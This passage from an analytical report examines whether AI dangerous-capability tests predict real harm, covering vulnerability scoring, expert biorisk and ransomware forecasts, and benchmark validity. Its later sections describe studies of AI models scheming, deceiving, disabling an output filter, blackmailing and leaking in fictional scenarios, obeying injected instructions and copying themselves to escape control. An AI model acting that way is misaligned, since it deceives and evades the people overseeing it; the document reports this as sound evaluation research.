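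*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team built and checked the third version. They had data on 192,035 published flaws and 6.4 million observations of attempted exploitation, collected over six and a half years by sensors around the world. Attackers had tried to exploit 12,243 of the flaws, or about 6%. The team trained its model on data up to the end of October 2022, scored every flaw as of December 1, and checked which ones attackers tried to exploit over the next 30 days.

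Attackers tried to exploit 78.5% of the flaws with a score of 0.36 or more that month, and these made up 67.8% of all the flaws they tried to exploit. The scores were also well calibrated. For example, attackers tried to exploit about 20% of the flaws given a 20% chance of an attempt.

The same data showed that an older measure, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), is a poor predictor of attacks. CVSS rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, and many companies use it to decide what to fix first. Attackers tried to exploit only 6.5% of the flaws rated 9.7 or higher that month, compared with about 4% expected from picking flaws at random. A dangerous-capability score is more like a severity rating than an EPSS score, because it describes what could happen rather than what usually does. Expecting attackers to favor the worst flaws was reasonable, and outcome data were needed to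 show how weak that tendency was.

Outcome data also let developers measure progress. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the fifth version, released in June 2026, scored 0.633, while the fourth scored 0.514 on the same data. A perfect system would score 1 and random guessing about 0.025. Empirical Security trains the model and sells support for it, but others can check this claim because the outcomes are recorded independently of the scores.

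EPSS still does not predict harm itself. The sensors count failed attempts, miss attacks they aren't programmed to recognize, and can't distinguish criminals from researchers. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that EPSS does not estimate how much damage an attack would do. Large outbreaks are rare here too. According to the Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, half of all exploited flaws never appear in more than 0.02% of organizations, and fewer than 5% appear in more than 10%.

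Software flaws are also easier to study than AI models in one respect. Nobody can exploit a flaw that isn't there, so whoever records an exploit doesn't have to judge what would have happened without the flaw.

### What stands in the way for AI

The worst harms are too rare to correlate with test results. EPSS was trained on thousands of exploited software flaws, but SecureBio had no AI-enabled biological attacks to put in its top tier.

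There are also few models to compare. Suppose researchers had complete records for ten models and found a correlation of 0.6 between score and harm. The usual 95% confidence interval would run from about zero to 0.9. Even that range assumes the models are unrelated, but many are successive versions from the same few companies. Recent models also have similar scores on tests such as the virology test, which makes any relationship harder to see.

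Models also don't stay in use long enough for their test results to be paired with harms. OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 between April and November 2026. Preparing a biological attack could take years, so a group might begin with one model and finish with a much later one, and no single score could be paired with the attack. Research has trouble keeping up too. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is a review published in October 2026, but the systems it covers date from no later than mid-2025. Medical prediction models also go out of date, though more slowly. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes every such model as having an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients and treatments change.

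Most information about how people use AI models is private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, and usage and its effects were among the least disclosed subjects. Companies were more willing to publish test results, so outsiders can often see a model's test results but not the data on harm to pair with them. When people download a model and run it on their own computers, even the developer may have no logs of how it is used.

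Privacy need not prevent test results and harms from being recorded in pairs. Security companies share their private sensor data with the group behind EPSS, which publishes the scores but not the underlying data. Something similar might work for AI, although a chat log reveals far more about a person than a sensor reading does. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI companies' current disclosures are mostly voluntary, follow no common standard and are not linked to reports of harm.

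Finally, causes are hard to prove, because an attacker may have used several models, a search engine and earlier training. Uuk and colleagues study a different danger, in which developers can no longer predict or steer an AI system. They warn that people may be unable to detect the most severe such incidents or trace them to a cause.

Companies could reduce the secrecy, and researchers could partly make up for the short life of models by combining records from several generations. That might be enough to build useful records for common harms such as fraud. But even if companies opened every log, there would be almost no mass-casualty attacks to record.

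### How acting on a score hides the outcome

Even complete records could mislead, because developers act on the scores. A high score leads them to add safeguards, restrict access or delay a release. If the precaution works, the predicted harm doesn't happen, and the test looks wrong.

Researchers can't observe what harm a withheld model would have caused, just as they can't observe whether a defendant jailed before trial would have returned to court if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) explains this difficulty using bail decisions. Judges tend to jail the people they consider risky, so the released defendants are not a random sample, and a prediction checked only against them may look better or worse than it is. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same gap in lending, hiring and health care, and studies what happens when the predictions also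 change people's behavior.

The 2017 paper describes a partial remedy, called contraction, that relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Researchers start with the defendants whom a lenient judge released, whose outcomes they know. They treat those with the highest predicted risk as if they had been jailed, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. They can then count how many of the remaining defendants failed to return to court and compare this with the stricter judge's results. AI developers also differ in strictness, but the method needs many similar cases spread among the decision-makers, and each developer decides on only a handful of its own models.

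A model released with strong safeguards is more like a patient who received treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. The doctors give fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure holds. The better the treatment works, the more the system will seem to have exaggerated the danger to anyone who later compares its warnings with the outcomes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* likewise finds that if a model gets worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients after doctors start using it, this may be a sign that it is helping patients.

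The table below applies this to AI, using invented numbers. The test is perfect in that each model's score is exactly ten times the number of serious incidents the model would cause in a year without safeguards.

| Invented model | Test score | Incidents without safeguards | What the developer does | Incidents observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 2 | Releases it without safeguards | 2 |
| B | 40 | 4 | Adds filters, which stop 3 | 1 |
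| C | 60 | 6 | Adds filters and account checks, which stop 5 | 1 |
| D | 80 | 8 | Adds the same measures, which stop 6 | 2 |
| E | 100 | 10 | Withholds it | No release, so no outcome |

Across the four released models, the correlation between score and observed incidents is zero. If an analyst counts model E as having no incidents, the correlation becomes −0.57, and models with higher scores appear to have fewer incidents.

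If the developers had logged the incidents that their safeguards stopped, the analyst could add them back and recover the true pattern for models A to D. But that would require knowing which blocked attempts would otherwise have succeeded, and most people a filter blocks were probably never going to build a weapon.

The hidden outcomes don't show that the tests work, though. If the scores were random numbers and developers still added safeguards whenever a score was high, the observed incidents could look just like those in the table. A developer who says "there was no harm because we acted on the warning" may be right, but the absence of harm is evidence for this only if there is an independent reason to think harm would otherwise have occurred. Acting on a false alarm can also hide the error. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts low chances of survival for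 a group of patients, who then don't receive a treatment that might have saved them and die as predicted. Likewise, if a developer withholds a harmless model because of a bad test, nobody will find out that it was harmless.

Medical researchers can deal with this by randomly assigning some hospitals to use a prediction system and others to go without, or by predicting what will happen under a specific treatment rather than in general. Nobody could ethically release a dangerous AI model to randomly chosen groups to see who attacks. Predicting harm under a specific set of safeguards is more realistic, which is why a paired record has to list the safeguards that were in force.

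EPSS largely avoids the problem because its sensors record attempts to exploit a flaw even when the target has already fixed it.

### The arithmetic of zero incidents

Without pairs, people often argue from the absence of incidents. Statisticians have a rule for how much an absence can show. If an event has the same probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance is 5% when *p* is approximately 3/*n*, and smaller when *p* is higher.

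*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons for samples larger than 30. A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a particular complication can say, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below 1%. This is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists apply the rule and warns that it can make a side effect nobody saw in trials look more common than it is.

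For AI, the rule's result depends on what counts as a trial. Suppose a million people use a model for a year and none carries out an attack. If each user counts as a trial, the attack rate is below three per million users. But if only ten of them tried, there were only ten trials, and each attempt could have had as much as a 26% chance of success. This figure comes from the exact equation because the sample is too small for the shortcut. Nobody knows the number of attempts, so a year without an attack among a million users is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

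The rule gives an upper limit, but often the question is which of two possible rates is right, and the likelihood ratio is more useful for that. Kaur uses it to define the *evidential ceiling* of a test, which is the most that one result could shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, given how much testing the budget allows. The most favorable result for the argument that a model is safe is one with no harmful output.

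Kaur calculates a ratio of 0.77 for 520 clean prompts from harm rates of one in 1,000 for the risky model and one in 2,000 for the acceptably safe one.

- If the model is risky, the chance of this result is 0.999^520, or about 59%.
- If it is acceptably safe, the chance is 0.9995^520, or about 77%.
- The likelihood ratio is 0.59 divided by 0.77, or about 0.77.

Someone who began with even odds that the model was risky should now put the chance at about 44%. The rule of three also shows that the evidence is weak, since 520 clean prompts only put the rate of harmful output below about one in 174, and both of the rates in question are far lower than that. One harmful output would also have been weak evidence, because it was only 1.54 times as likely to come from the risky model as from the safe one. Rescoring or regrouping the same results cannot raise the limit on how strong the evidence can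 be. Raising it requires more trials, or a procedure that separates risky from safe models more sharply.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but test prompts often aren't. Writers tend to produce many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. This clustering always weakens a clean result. Kaur gives a standard, approximate correction, in which testers divide the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the 520 prompts count as only about 153 independent ones. The likelihood ratio rises to roughly 0.93, so the clean result is hardly evidence.

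The same method applies to years without a catastrophe. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is either 0.3% or 1.5%, two figures from a survey of expert forecasts. A year without one has a probability of 99.7% at the lower figure and 98.5% at the higher. The ratio is 0.985/0.997, or about 0.988, so one such year would take someone from even odds to a 49.7% chance that the higher figure is right. Ten such years would lower that chance only to 47%. Shifting the odds tenfold would take ln(0.1)/ln(0.985/0.997), or about 190, such years.

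A single catastrophe would shift the odds fivefold the other way, as much as about 133 years without one. Testers can pay to run more prompts, but they have to wait for more years of data. The calculation also assumes that the yearly chance of a catastrophe stays the same and that one year doesn't affect the next. Because AI models change every few months, a 2026 without a catastrophe is even weaker evidence about 2030 than the calculation suggests.

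The amount of evidence a regulator needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. Under Kaur's rule, a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one should demand a likelihood ratio of 0.01. In the example of the two yearly rates, reaching that ratio would take about 380 years without an incident.

### What a quiet record is worth

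The absence of catastrophes does count against the most alarming claims. If someone had put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 50%, three years without one would shift the odds about eightfold toward the 0.3% figure. The absence of a harm is also informative when that harm should be common. If a model was expected to make a certain kind of fraud much easier for millions of people, and banks were watching for it, a year without any increase in that fraud would be good evidence that the model had not had that effect.

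How much an absence of recorded harm counts as evidence depends on how thoroughly people looked for harm. When a study reports no serious side effects from a treatment, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thorough the search was, how many patients took part and for how long. Official lists of incidents can omit many cases. In December 2022, a US government list of flaws that attackers were known to have exploited contained only 5.9% of the flaws on which EPSS sensors detected exploitation attempts. A mass-casualty attack would be much harder to overlook than an attempted break-in, but AI's role in it might still go unnoticed, and near misses may never become public.

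A year without reported harm is also evidence about a model together with its safeguards and users. It can't show that the model would be harmless if a company removed the safeguards or someone stole and published the weights. It also doesn't show that the safeguards prevented harm, since there may have been no capable attacker to stop.

People's conclusions about rare catastrophes depend mostly on what they believed beforehand. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistical paper on events that haven't happened yet, recommends basing the starting estimate on everything already known, because starting estimates meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting advice. It also warns that using the 95% upper limit in place of the real estimate, as a precaution, can lead to bad decisions later. No one will live long enough to learn from experience whether the yearly risk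 is 0.3% or 1.5%, so it matters a great deal how those two numbers were derived.

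## Expert forecasts and risk models

The 0.3% and 1.5% are median answers from a survey of experts, because there had been too few attacks to calculate a rate. Governments rely on such judgments partly because waiting for better evidence is risky. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable. Researchers use expert judgment in two main ways. Some ask experts directly how likely a harm is if AI reaches a certain score. Others break the harm into steps, ask experts about each step, and combine the answers into an overall estimate.

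### Forecasts tied to the virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes its 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Twenty-seven of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The institute asked respondents how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. It then asked how their answers would change under 13 scenarios about AI's abilities. In one scenario, AI tested in the first quarter of 2026 matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

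The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3% overall and at 1.5% if AI matched the top team. The superforecasters gave similar answers. In another scenario, where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. It dropped to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

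The experts expected AI to reach the virology result much later than it did. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected it after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then compared models with teams of virologists and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025.

These forecasts don't show that the risk is now 1.5%. A single forecaster could consistently give both 0.3% and 1.5% only if they thought the virology result had at most a one-in-five chance of arriving by early 2026, since a fifth of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Someone who thought the result that unlikely would also take it as a sign that AI in general was advancing faster than expected. Part of the fivefold increase may therefore reflect other abilities that the forecaster assumed would come with it.

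The experts' answers were also not very consistent. Their median risk estimate was slightly lower for a scenario in which half of all non-experts could make live influenza than for one with a high score on laboratory questions, although the first is far closer to an epidemic. Medians from a small group are noisy, but the experts do not seem to have distinguished clearly between knowledge and practical ability.

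In a later round, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after August 2025, when AI had already matched the top team. They used a slightly broader definition of the harm, which included outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was still 0.3%, whereas the earlier answers, taken literally, imply something closer to 1.5%. The two results don't clearly contradict each other, because the later respondents were a different group and some may have expected safeguards to offset the danger. But the gap is another good reason not to treat 1.5% as the measured effect of a test score.

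### Turning a benchmark score into an estimate of damage

Risk models spell out the reasoning that links a test score to real-world harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, identifies only a few publications as the foundation for this work. Several come from SaferAI, an AI risk management organization. SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with an estimate of the harm that would occur without AI. Experts then estimate how a given benchmark score would change each part of the calculation.

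In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They divided an attempt into steps using ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' tactics. They measured AI's ability with the benchmarks Cybench, a set of security puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

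One of the nine scenarios is a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company, in which criminals steal and encrypt its data and demand payment. The table gives the most likely chance of success at each step, assuming the attacker has completed the earlier ones. The baseline figures come from industry data and expert review. The figures with AI are for the best models of October 2025.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
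|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% | 66% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 76% |
| Moving through the network | 65% | 70% |
| Encrypting the data | 80% | 82% |
| Four other steps combined | 59% | 59% |
| **Whole attack (product)** | **6.4%** | **10.3%** |

The other four steps stay the same because each already succeeds at least 85% of the time, and the team did not ask for new estimates of them.

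Without AI, ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, each attempt has a 0.064 chance of success, and a success costs the victim about $0.8 million. That gives 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. With AI, the most likely values are 12 groups, 215 attempts and about $0.91 million. As an illustration, multiplying these by the higher chance of success gives about $240 million. No single step of an attack improves by more than 11 percentage points, but the small gains together more than double the total.

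Murray and his co-authors also asked each expert for the lowest and highest plausible values and a degree of confidence in that range. In each of 100,000 runs, a computer picked an expert at random, drew a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. The 5th percentile of the results was about $9 million a year and the 95th about $1.7 billion, with a most likely value of $103 million. That is lower than the $240 million obtained by multiplying best guesses, because the ranges for several steps extend much further below the best guess than above it. The range for getting in, for example, is 18% to 93%, and a low value for any one step lowers the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

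All the figures with AI come from a language model. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine agreed to take part, but they covered only the ransomware scenario, which alone required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. The team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce estimates for all nine scenarios as five imaginary experts. Where the human experts and the model estimated the same quantities, their estimates were close for the chances of success, but the model's were up to 70% lower for numbers of attackers and amounts of damage. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the model's.

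The estimates also assume that attackers have full use of the AI, without safeguards, and that defenders don't improve. They describe a hypothetical situation, so a year of lower losses would not prove them wrong.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* presents a comparable model for biology, based on past cases, expert judgment and rates of similar events. If AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also gave significant help in a study of attack planning, the estimated yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Expert reviewers and forecasters gave similar medians, all with high uncertainty. The figures imply roughly two million deaths per epidemic, so the estimate of expected deaths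 depends as much on a guess about severity as on one about probability.

### Checking the forecasters

Forecasts of the yearly risk can't be checked in any useful time, as the calculation on quiet years showed. Forecasts of nearer events can be checked, and the experts misjudged the date of the virology result by at least five years. As another check, Parry and colleagues had their 77 forecasters predict the results of a trial run by Active Site, in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Some novices had only the internet, and others also had AI models.

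| Share of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters expected AI to help a great deal, but the trial found no statistically significant difference. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although there were only 17 virologists and the gaps between groups of forecasters could be due to chance. People who do this work every day may find it hard to imagine how well a beginner will do.

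Experts expected AI to take much longer to do well on the virology test than it did, and forecasters expected it to help novices in the lab much more than it did. Both errors are what one would expect if people overestimate how closely high test scores go with practical help, and the 1.5% forecast depends on that link. However, the surveys covered different groups, and one trial with models from mid-2025 is limited evidence about newer models.

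Forecasters also disagree widely. In the later survey, a quarter put the yearly risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. An earlier tournament had 170 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half subject experts. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams reports that the superforecasters generally gave lower risks of biological catastrophe than the experts did. The gap was smallest for natural pathogens, at 1% and 0.85%, where both groups also had the most history to go on. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls the tournament's forecasts probably the best in existence but acknowledges that they may be wrong.

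Much of the disagreement is about things that capability tests don't measure. The United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in biological and biomedical sciences, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet its deadliest modern bioweapon attack, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed five people. This may mean that few people with the skill to carry out an attack want to, so spreading the skill adds little danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues instead that many people may have the motive but lack the skill, which AI could supply. Two forecasters could agree on every test result and still give very different risk estimates because they disagree about how many such people exist.

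That may be why the trial result shifted the estimates so little. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Even among the 15 who had predicted the trial result best, the estimate fell only from 0.18% to 0.10%. The estimates also moved closer together, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the result, so the narrower range is weak evidence of greater accuracy.

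### Anchoring on the score

A risk model relies on experts to estimate what a benchmark score means for an attack, and seeing the score may itself raise their estimates. In the pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group was to succeed at a single step, creating and deploying malware. They told the experts that the chance was 25% without AI, then presented five Cybench tasks in order of difficulty. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve these tasks. For each task, the experts estimated the chance of success if that was the hardest task the AI could reliably solve.

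The estimates rose to 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. Some participants said afterwards that the order had inclined them to raise their answer each time. Participants also had only seven and a half minutes to read about a task and make a first estimate. Seven people completed the exercise, and the team discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the question.

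The remaining five had worked in two separate groups. On the fourth task, the three people in one group settled on 55–60% after a discussion that moved one of them up from 40% to 55%. The two in the other group both said 33%. The first group thought that criminals often lack technical skill, so AI that could solve such problems would help them greatly. The second thought that tidy puzzles have little to do with the messy work of building malware. If the team had run only the first group, the result would have looked like a consensus.

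Murray and colleagues recognize that more puzzles of the same kind would not settle this argument, and they recommend tests closer to real attacks, including trials with people. Researchers could also measure the anchoring directly, for example by varying the order of the tasks between experts or telling some of them about an irrelevant score. If the irrelevant score raised the estimates as much as the real one, the mapping would be worthless.

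In the larger project, Murray and colleagues used Cybench even for the step in which criminals negotiate a ransom, although it does not test negotiation and many of the experts found it hard to generalize from Cybench to negotiation. For one of the quantities, one expert gave the same answer at every level of ability. The report acknowledges that no objective data connect a benchmark score to any of the increases the experts estimated.

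### How errors multiply

Breaking an attack into steps makes each question easier to answer, but the errors multiply when the estimates are combined. Suppose an attack has nine steps and an expert overestimates the chance of success at each by a tenth. The estimate for the whole attack is then 1.1^9, or about 2.4, times the true value. If the expert instead underestimates each by a tenth, the result is 0.9^9, or about 0.39, times the true value, roughly a sixth of the first estimate.

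Independent errors partly cancel out. If each step's estimate is typically off by a tenth in either direction, the total is typically off by only about a third. But an expert who thinks AI is overrated probably thinks so at every step, and a misleading benchmark affects every estimate based on it. SaferAI draws all the values from one expert at a time, which keeps such consistent optimism or pessimism in the results but can't reveal an error that all the experts share.

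The way experts express uncertainty can even reverse a finding. In two of the nine scenarios, the calculation showed less harm with AI than without it. This was partly because the simulated experts expected current tools to get in skilled attackers' way, and partly because they gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which cut off the costly extremes and lowered the average. A reader who saw only the totals might conclude that AI protects large companies from ransomware.

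### The case for explicit numbers

SaferAI's team accepts most of these criticisms and advises against using its exact figures for decisions. It argues that publishing specific numbers lets experts pinpoint where they disagree and refine the estimates together, which they can't do with qualitative assessments alone. The pilot study succeeded at this by turning a general disagreement about AI and cybercrime into a specific one about whether puzzles resemble malware development.

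Explicit estimates can also be checked in part. The ransomware baseline implies that if all such criminals earned about the same, they would collect around $600 million a year in ransoms. One industry estimate for 2024 was $813 million, which is reasonable support for the baseline but not for the added effect of AI. Forecasters can also state before a trial how its results would change their estimates. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the yearly risk if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

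Experts can also judge cases that no realistic trial could test, such as state hackers attacking a weapons manufacturer or an AI model that doesn't exist yet. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses expert judgment to estimate the risks of power plants for similar reasons, but reactor analysts can check many of their inputs against records of how often pumps and valves fail. AI risk modelers have some data of that kind for ordinary cybercrime and almost none for AI-enabled bioterrorism.

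This defense justifies making the estimates and shows how they could improve, but it does not make the current ones accurate. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that research on AI and biological risk was often speculative or limited in its methods, and a model built on such research has the same limits however carefully modelers combine the numbers.

### How much certainty judgment can support

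Under GRADE, judgment alone can support at most low certainty, and only for claims about direction. Forecasters of every kind raised their estimates of biological risk when told to assume that novices did better with AI. Their agreement is some evidence, because between them they knew about laboratories, terrorism and forecasting. But they had largely the same public evidence, and none had seen an outcome.

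The certainty of a rate, such as 1.5% a year or $103 million in damage, is very low. In both the biological survey and the ransomware model, the plausible values differ by a factor of about 200, and nobody has checked the link from score to harm. Averaging over more experts would give a more stable estimate, but it would not remove a mistake they all shared. Forecasts could receive a higher grade if the forecasters had a long record of accurate predictions on similar questions, as weather forecasters do, because that record would itself be evidence.

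## Tests checked against other tests

When researchers lack data on outcomes, they can supplement their judgment by checking one test against another. They run both on the same models and see whether the models that do well on one also do well on the other. Agreement between two measures of the same thing, which psychologists call convergent validity, is a reason to think that both tests measure something real.

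Agreement between tests is much weaker evidence than agreement with harm, because a test can correlate with another test that predicts harm without predicting harm itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that test A has a correlation of 0.8 with test B, and B has a correlation of 0.5 with harm. A's correlation with harm could then be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92, which is the product of the two correlations, 0.4, plus or minus √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.5²)), or about 0.52. It could be near zero or even negative because A may not share the part of B that correlates with harm. For dangerous-capability tests, nobody knows how strongly the second test correlates with harm either.

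Tests of unrelated abilities may also agree because newer AI models tend to do better at almost everything. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because both increase with age.

### Apollo Research's early-warning tests

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, in which a model deceives or works against people to pursue a goal that conflicts with theirs. In May 2024, it built early-warning tests for reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what others know, two abilities it thought a scheming model would need. In one task, the model must write an email containing a word that a filter blocks, so it must notice that something is altering its output and take the word off the filter's list. In another, it uses a doctor's email to order supplies for a gender reveal party and must keep the baby's sex from the parent. Apollo used these tests for its assessment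 in the safety document for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

That December, Apollo published tests of scheming itself. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) checks the earlier precursor tests against them. Apollo ran 22 models 100 times on each test, at three levels of difficulty, with more hints in the easier versions.

Scores on the early-warning tests had a correlation of 0.816 with an index of general capability. For the scheming tests, the correlation was 0.412, which narrowly missed statistical significance with 22 models. Squaring the correlations shows that about 67% of the variation in early-warning scores goes with general capability, compared with about 17% for scheming scores. Apollo attributes the weaker correlation to the scheming tests partly measuring whether a model is inclined to scheme, not only whether it can.

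A company would use an early-warning test as a trigger, so Apollo also tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each level of difficulty, with one threshold for the early-warning tests and one for scheming. A useful pair would let a company say, for example, that no model below 0.3 on the early-warning tests scores above 0.1 on scheming. Many pairs missed models that scored above the scheming threshold. Some missed few models, but often only because the scheming threshold was very high, such as 0.85. Apollo judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk uses.

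The early-warning scores explained little of the variation in scheming scores, and the easy versions predicted them better than the hard ones. Many hard tasks depended on a single unusual insight. Very capable models often scored zero on the email task because they didn't check whether something was changing their output.

Apollo calls this a research note, less rigorous than its published papers, and warns against drawing broad conclusions from one small set of tests. It considers both sets flawed, so problems with the scheming tests may partly explain the poor match. The result is still a useful counterexample, because experienced testers built an early-warning test for a specific danger and it poorly predicted results even on their own later test. Apollo recommends testing the ability of interest directly wherever possible. By that standard, a quiz on laboratory knowledge is also an early-warning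 test, since an attacker needs more than knowledge.

### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

A later comparison did more to separate safety from general capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether a developer choosing a model to work as an agent, using tools over many steps, could substitute one safety benchmark for another. They examined four:

- R-Judge gives the model records of what an agent did and asks which were unsafe.
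- InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads.
- AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks.

The tests covered up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, made by nine developers. Eighteen models had usable scores on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, but only five had scores on AgentDojo.

The 18 models ranked in a different order on each benchmark. Llama 3.1 8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm, 0.89 out of 1, but was the worst at recognizing harmless records on R-Judge, getting 4% of them right. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model may look safe because it is incompetent. R-Judge's headline score can also mislead, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.69, a higher score than five of the 21 models with valid results.

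An early finding also disappeared as the audit grew. Among the first seven models, those that were safer on AgentHarm tended to be worse at recognizing harmless records on R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative. Even a strong correlation across a handful of models is therefore weak evidence.

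To account for general capability, the team gave each model two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, and averaged the results. They used a model's rank on knowledge to predict its rank on a safety benchmark and on a separate outcome, then compared the errors in the two predictions. If models that rank as safer than predicted also do better than predicted on the outcome, the benchmark adds information that the knowledge tests lack.

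They had set aside three outcomes for this purpose: success on simulated retail tasks, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The table's first row gives plain rank correlations, and the other rows give what remained after the adjustment for knowledge.

| Predictor | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
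|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge (recognizing harmless records) | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Of the adjusted associations, only the one between AgentHarm and jailbreaks was clearly different from zero, and its 95% interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97 across 19 models. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so they ought to agree. With so few models, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships (about 0.62 or more for task success), so the other results don't show that the benchmarks are useless. The apparent tendency of more knowledgeable models to blackmail and leak more shrank from −0.44 to −0.16 when the team expanded the group to 40 models.

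Wang and colleagues state that none of their three outcomes estimates harm in deployment. Their benchmarks mostly measure how a model behaves, whereas dangerous-capability tests measure what it can do. Scores on two biology tests might correlate only because newer models do better on both, so the adjustment would be just as useful there.

### Loss of control and the missing standard

Medical researchers can check a quick test for an infection against a slower, definitive one. Agreement with an accepted standard is called criterion validity. Predictive validity is usually considered a form of criterion validity in which the standard is a later outcome.

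Uuk and colleagues reviewed the evidence on loss of control by assessing 19 studies of eight properties that could help a model escape human control, such as strategic deception and the ability to copy itself to other computers. Three of the researchers independently rated each study on construct validity, external validity and content validity, which is how fully a test covers the ability in question, and they settled disagreements by majority vote. They left out criterion validity because the properties have no accepted standard.

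No study had high external validity, and no property got a more positive verdict than "weakly plausible". The verdicts describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely the danger is. Strategic deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. The verdict on self-copying was "speculative" because the two available studies supported opposite conclusions.

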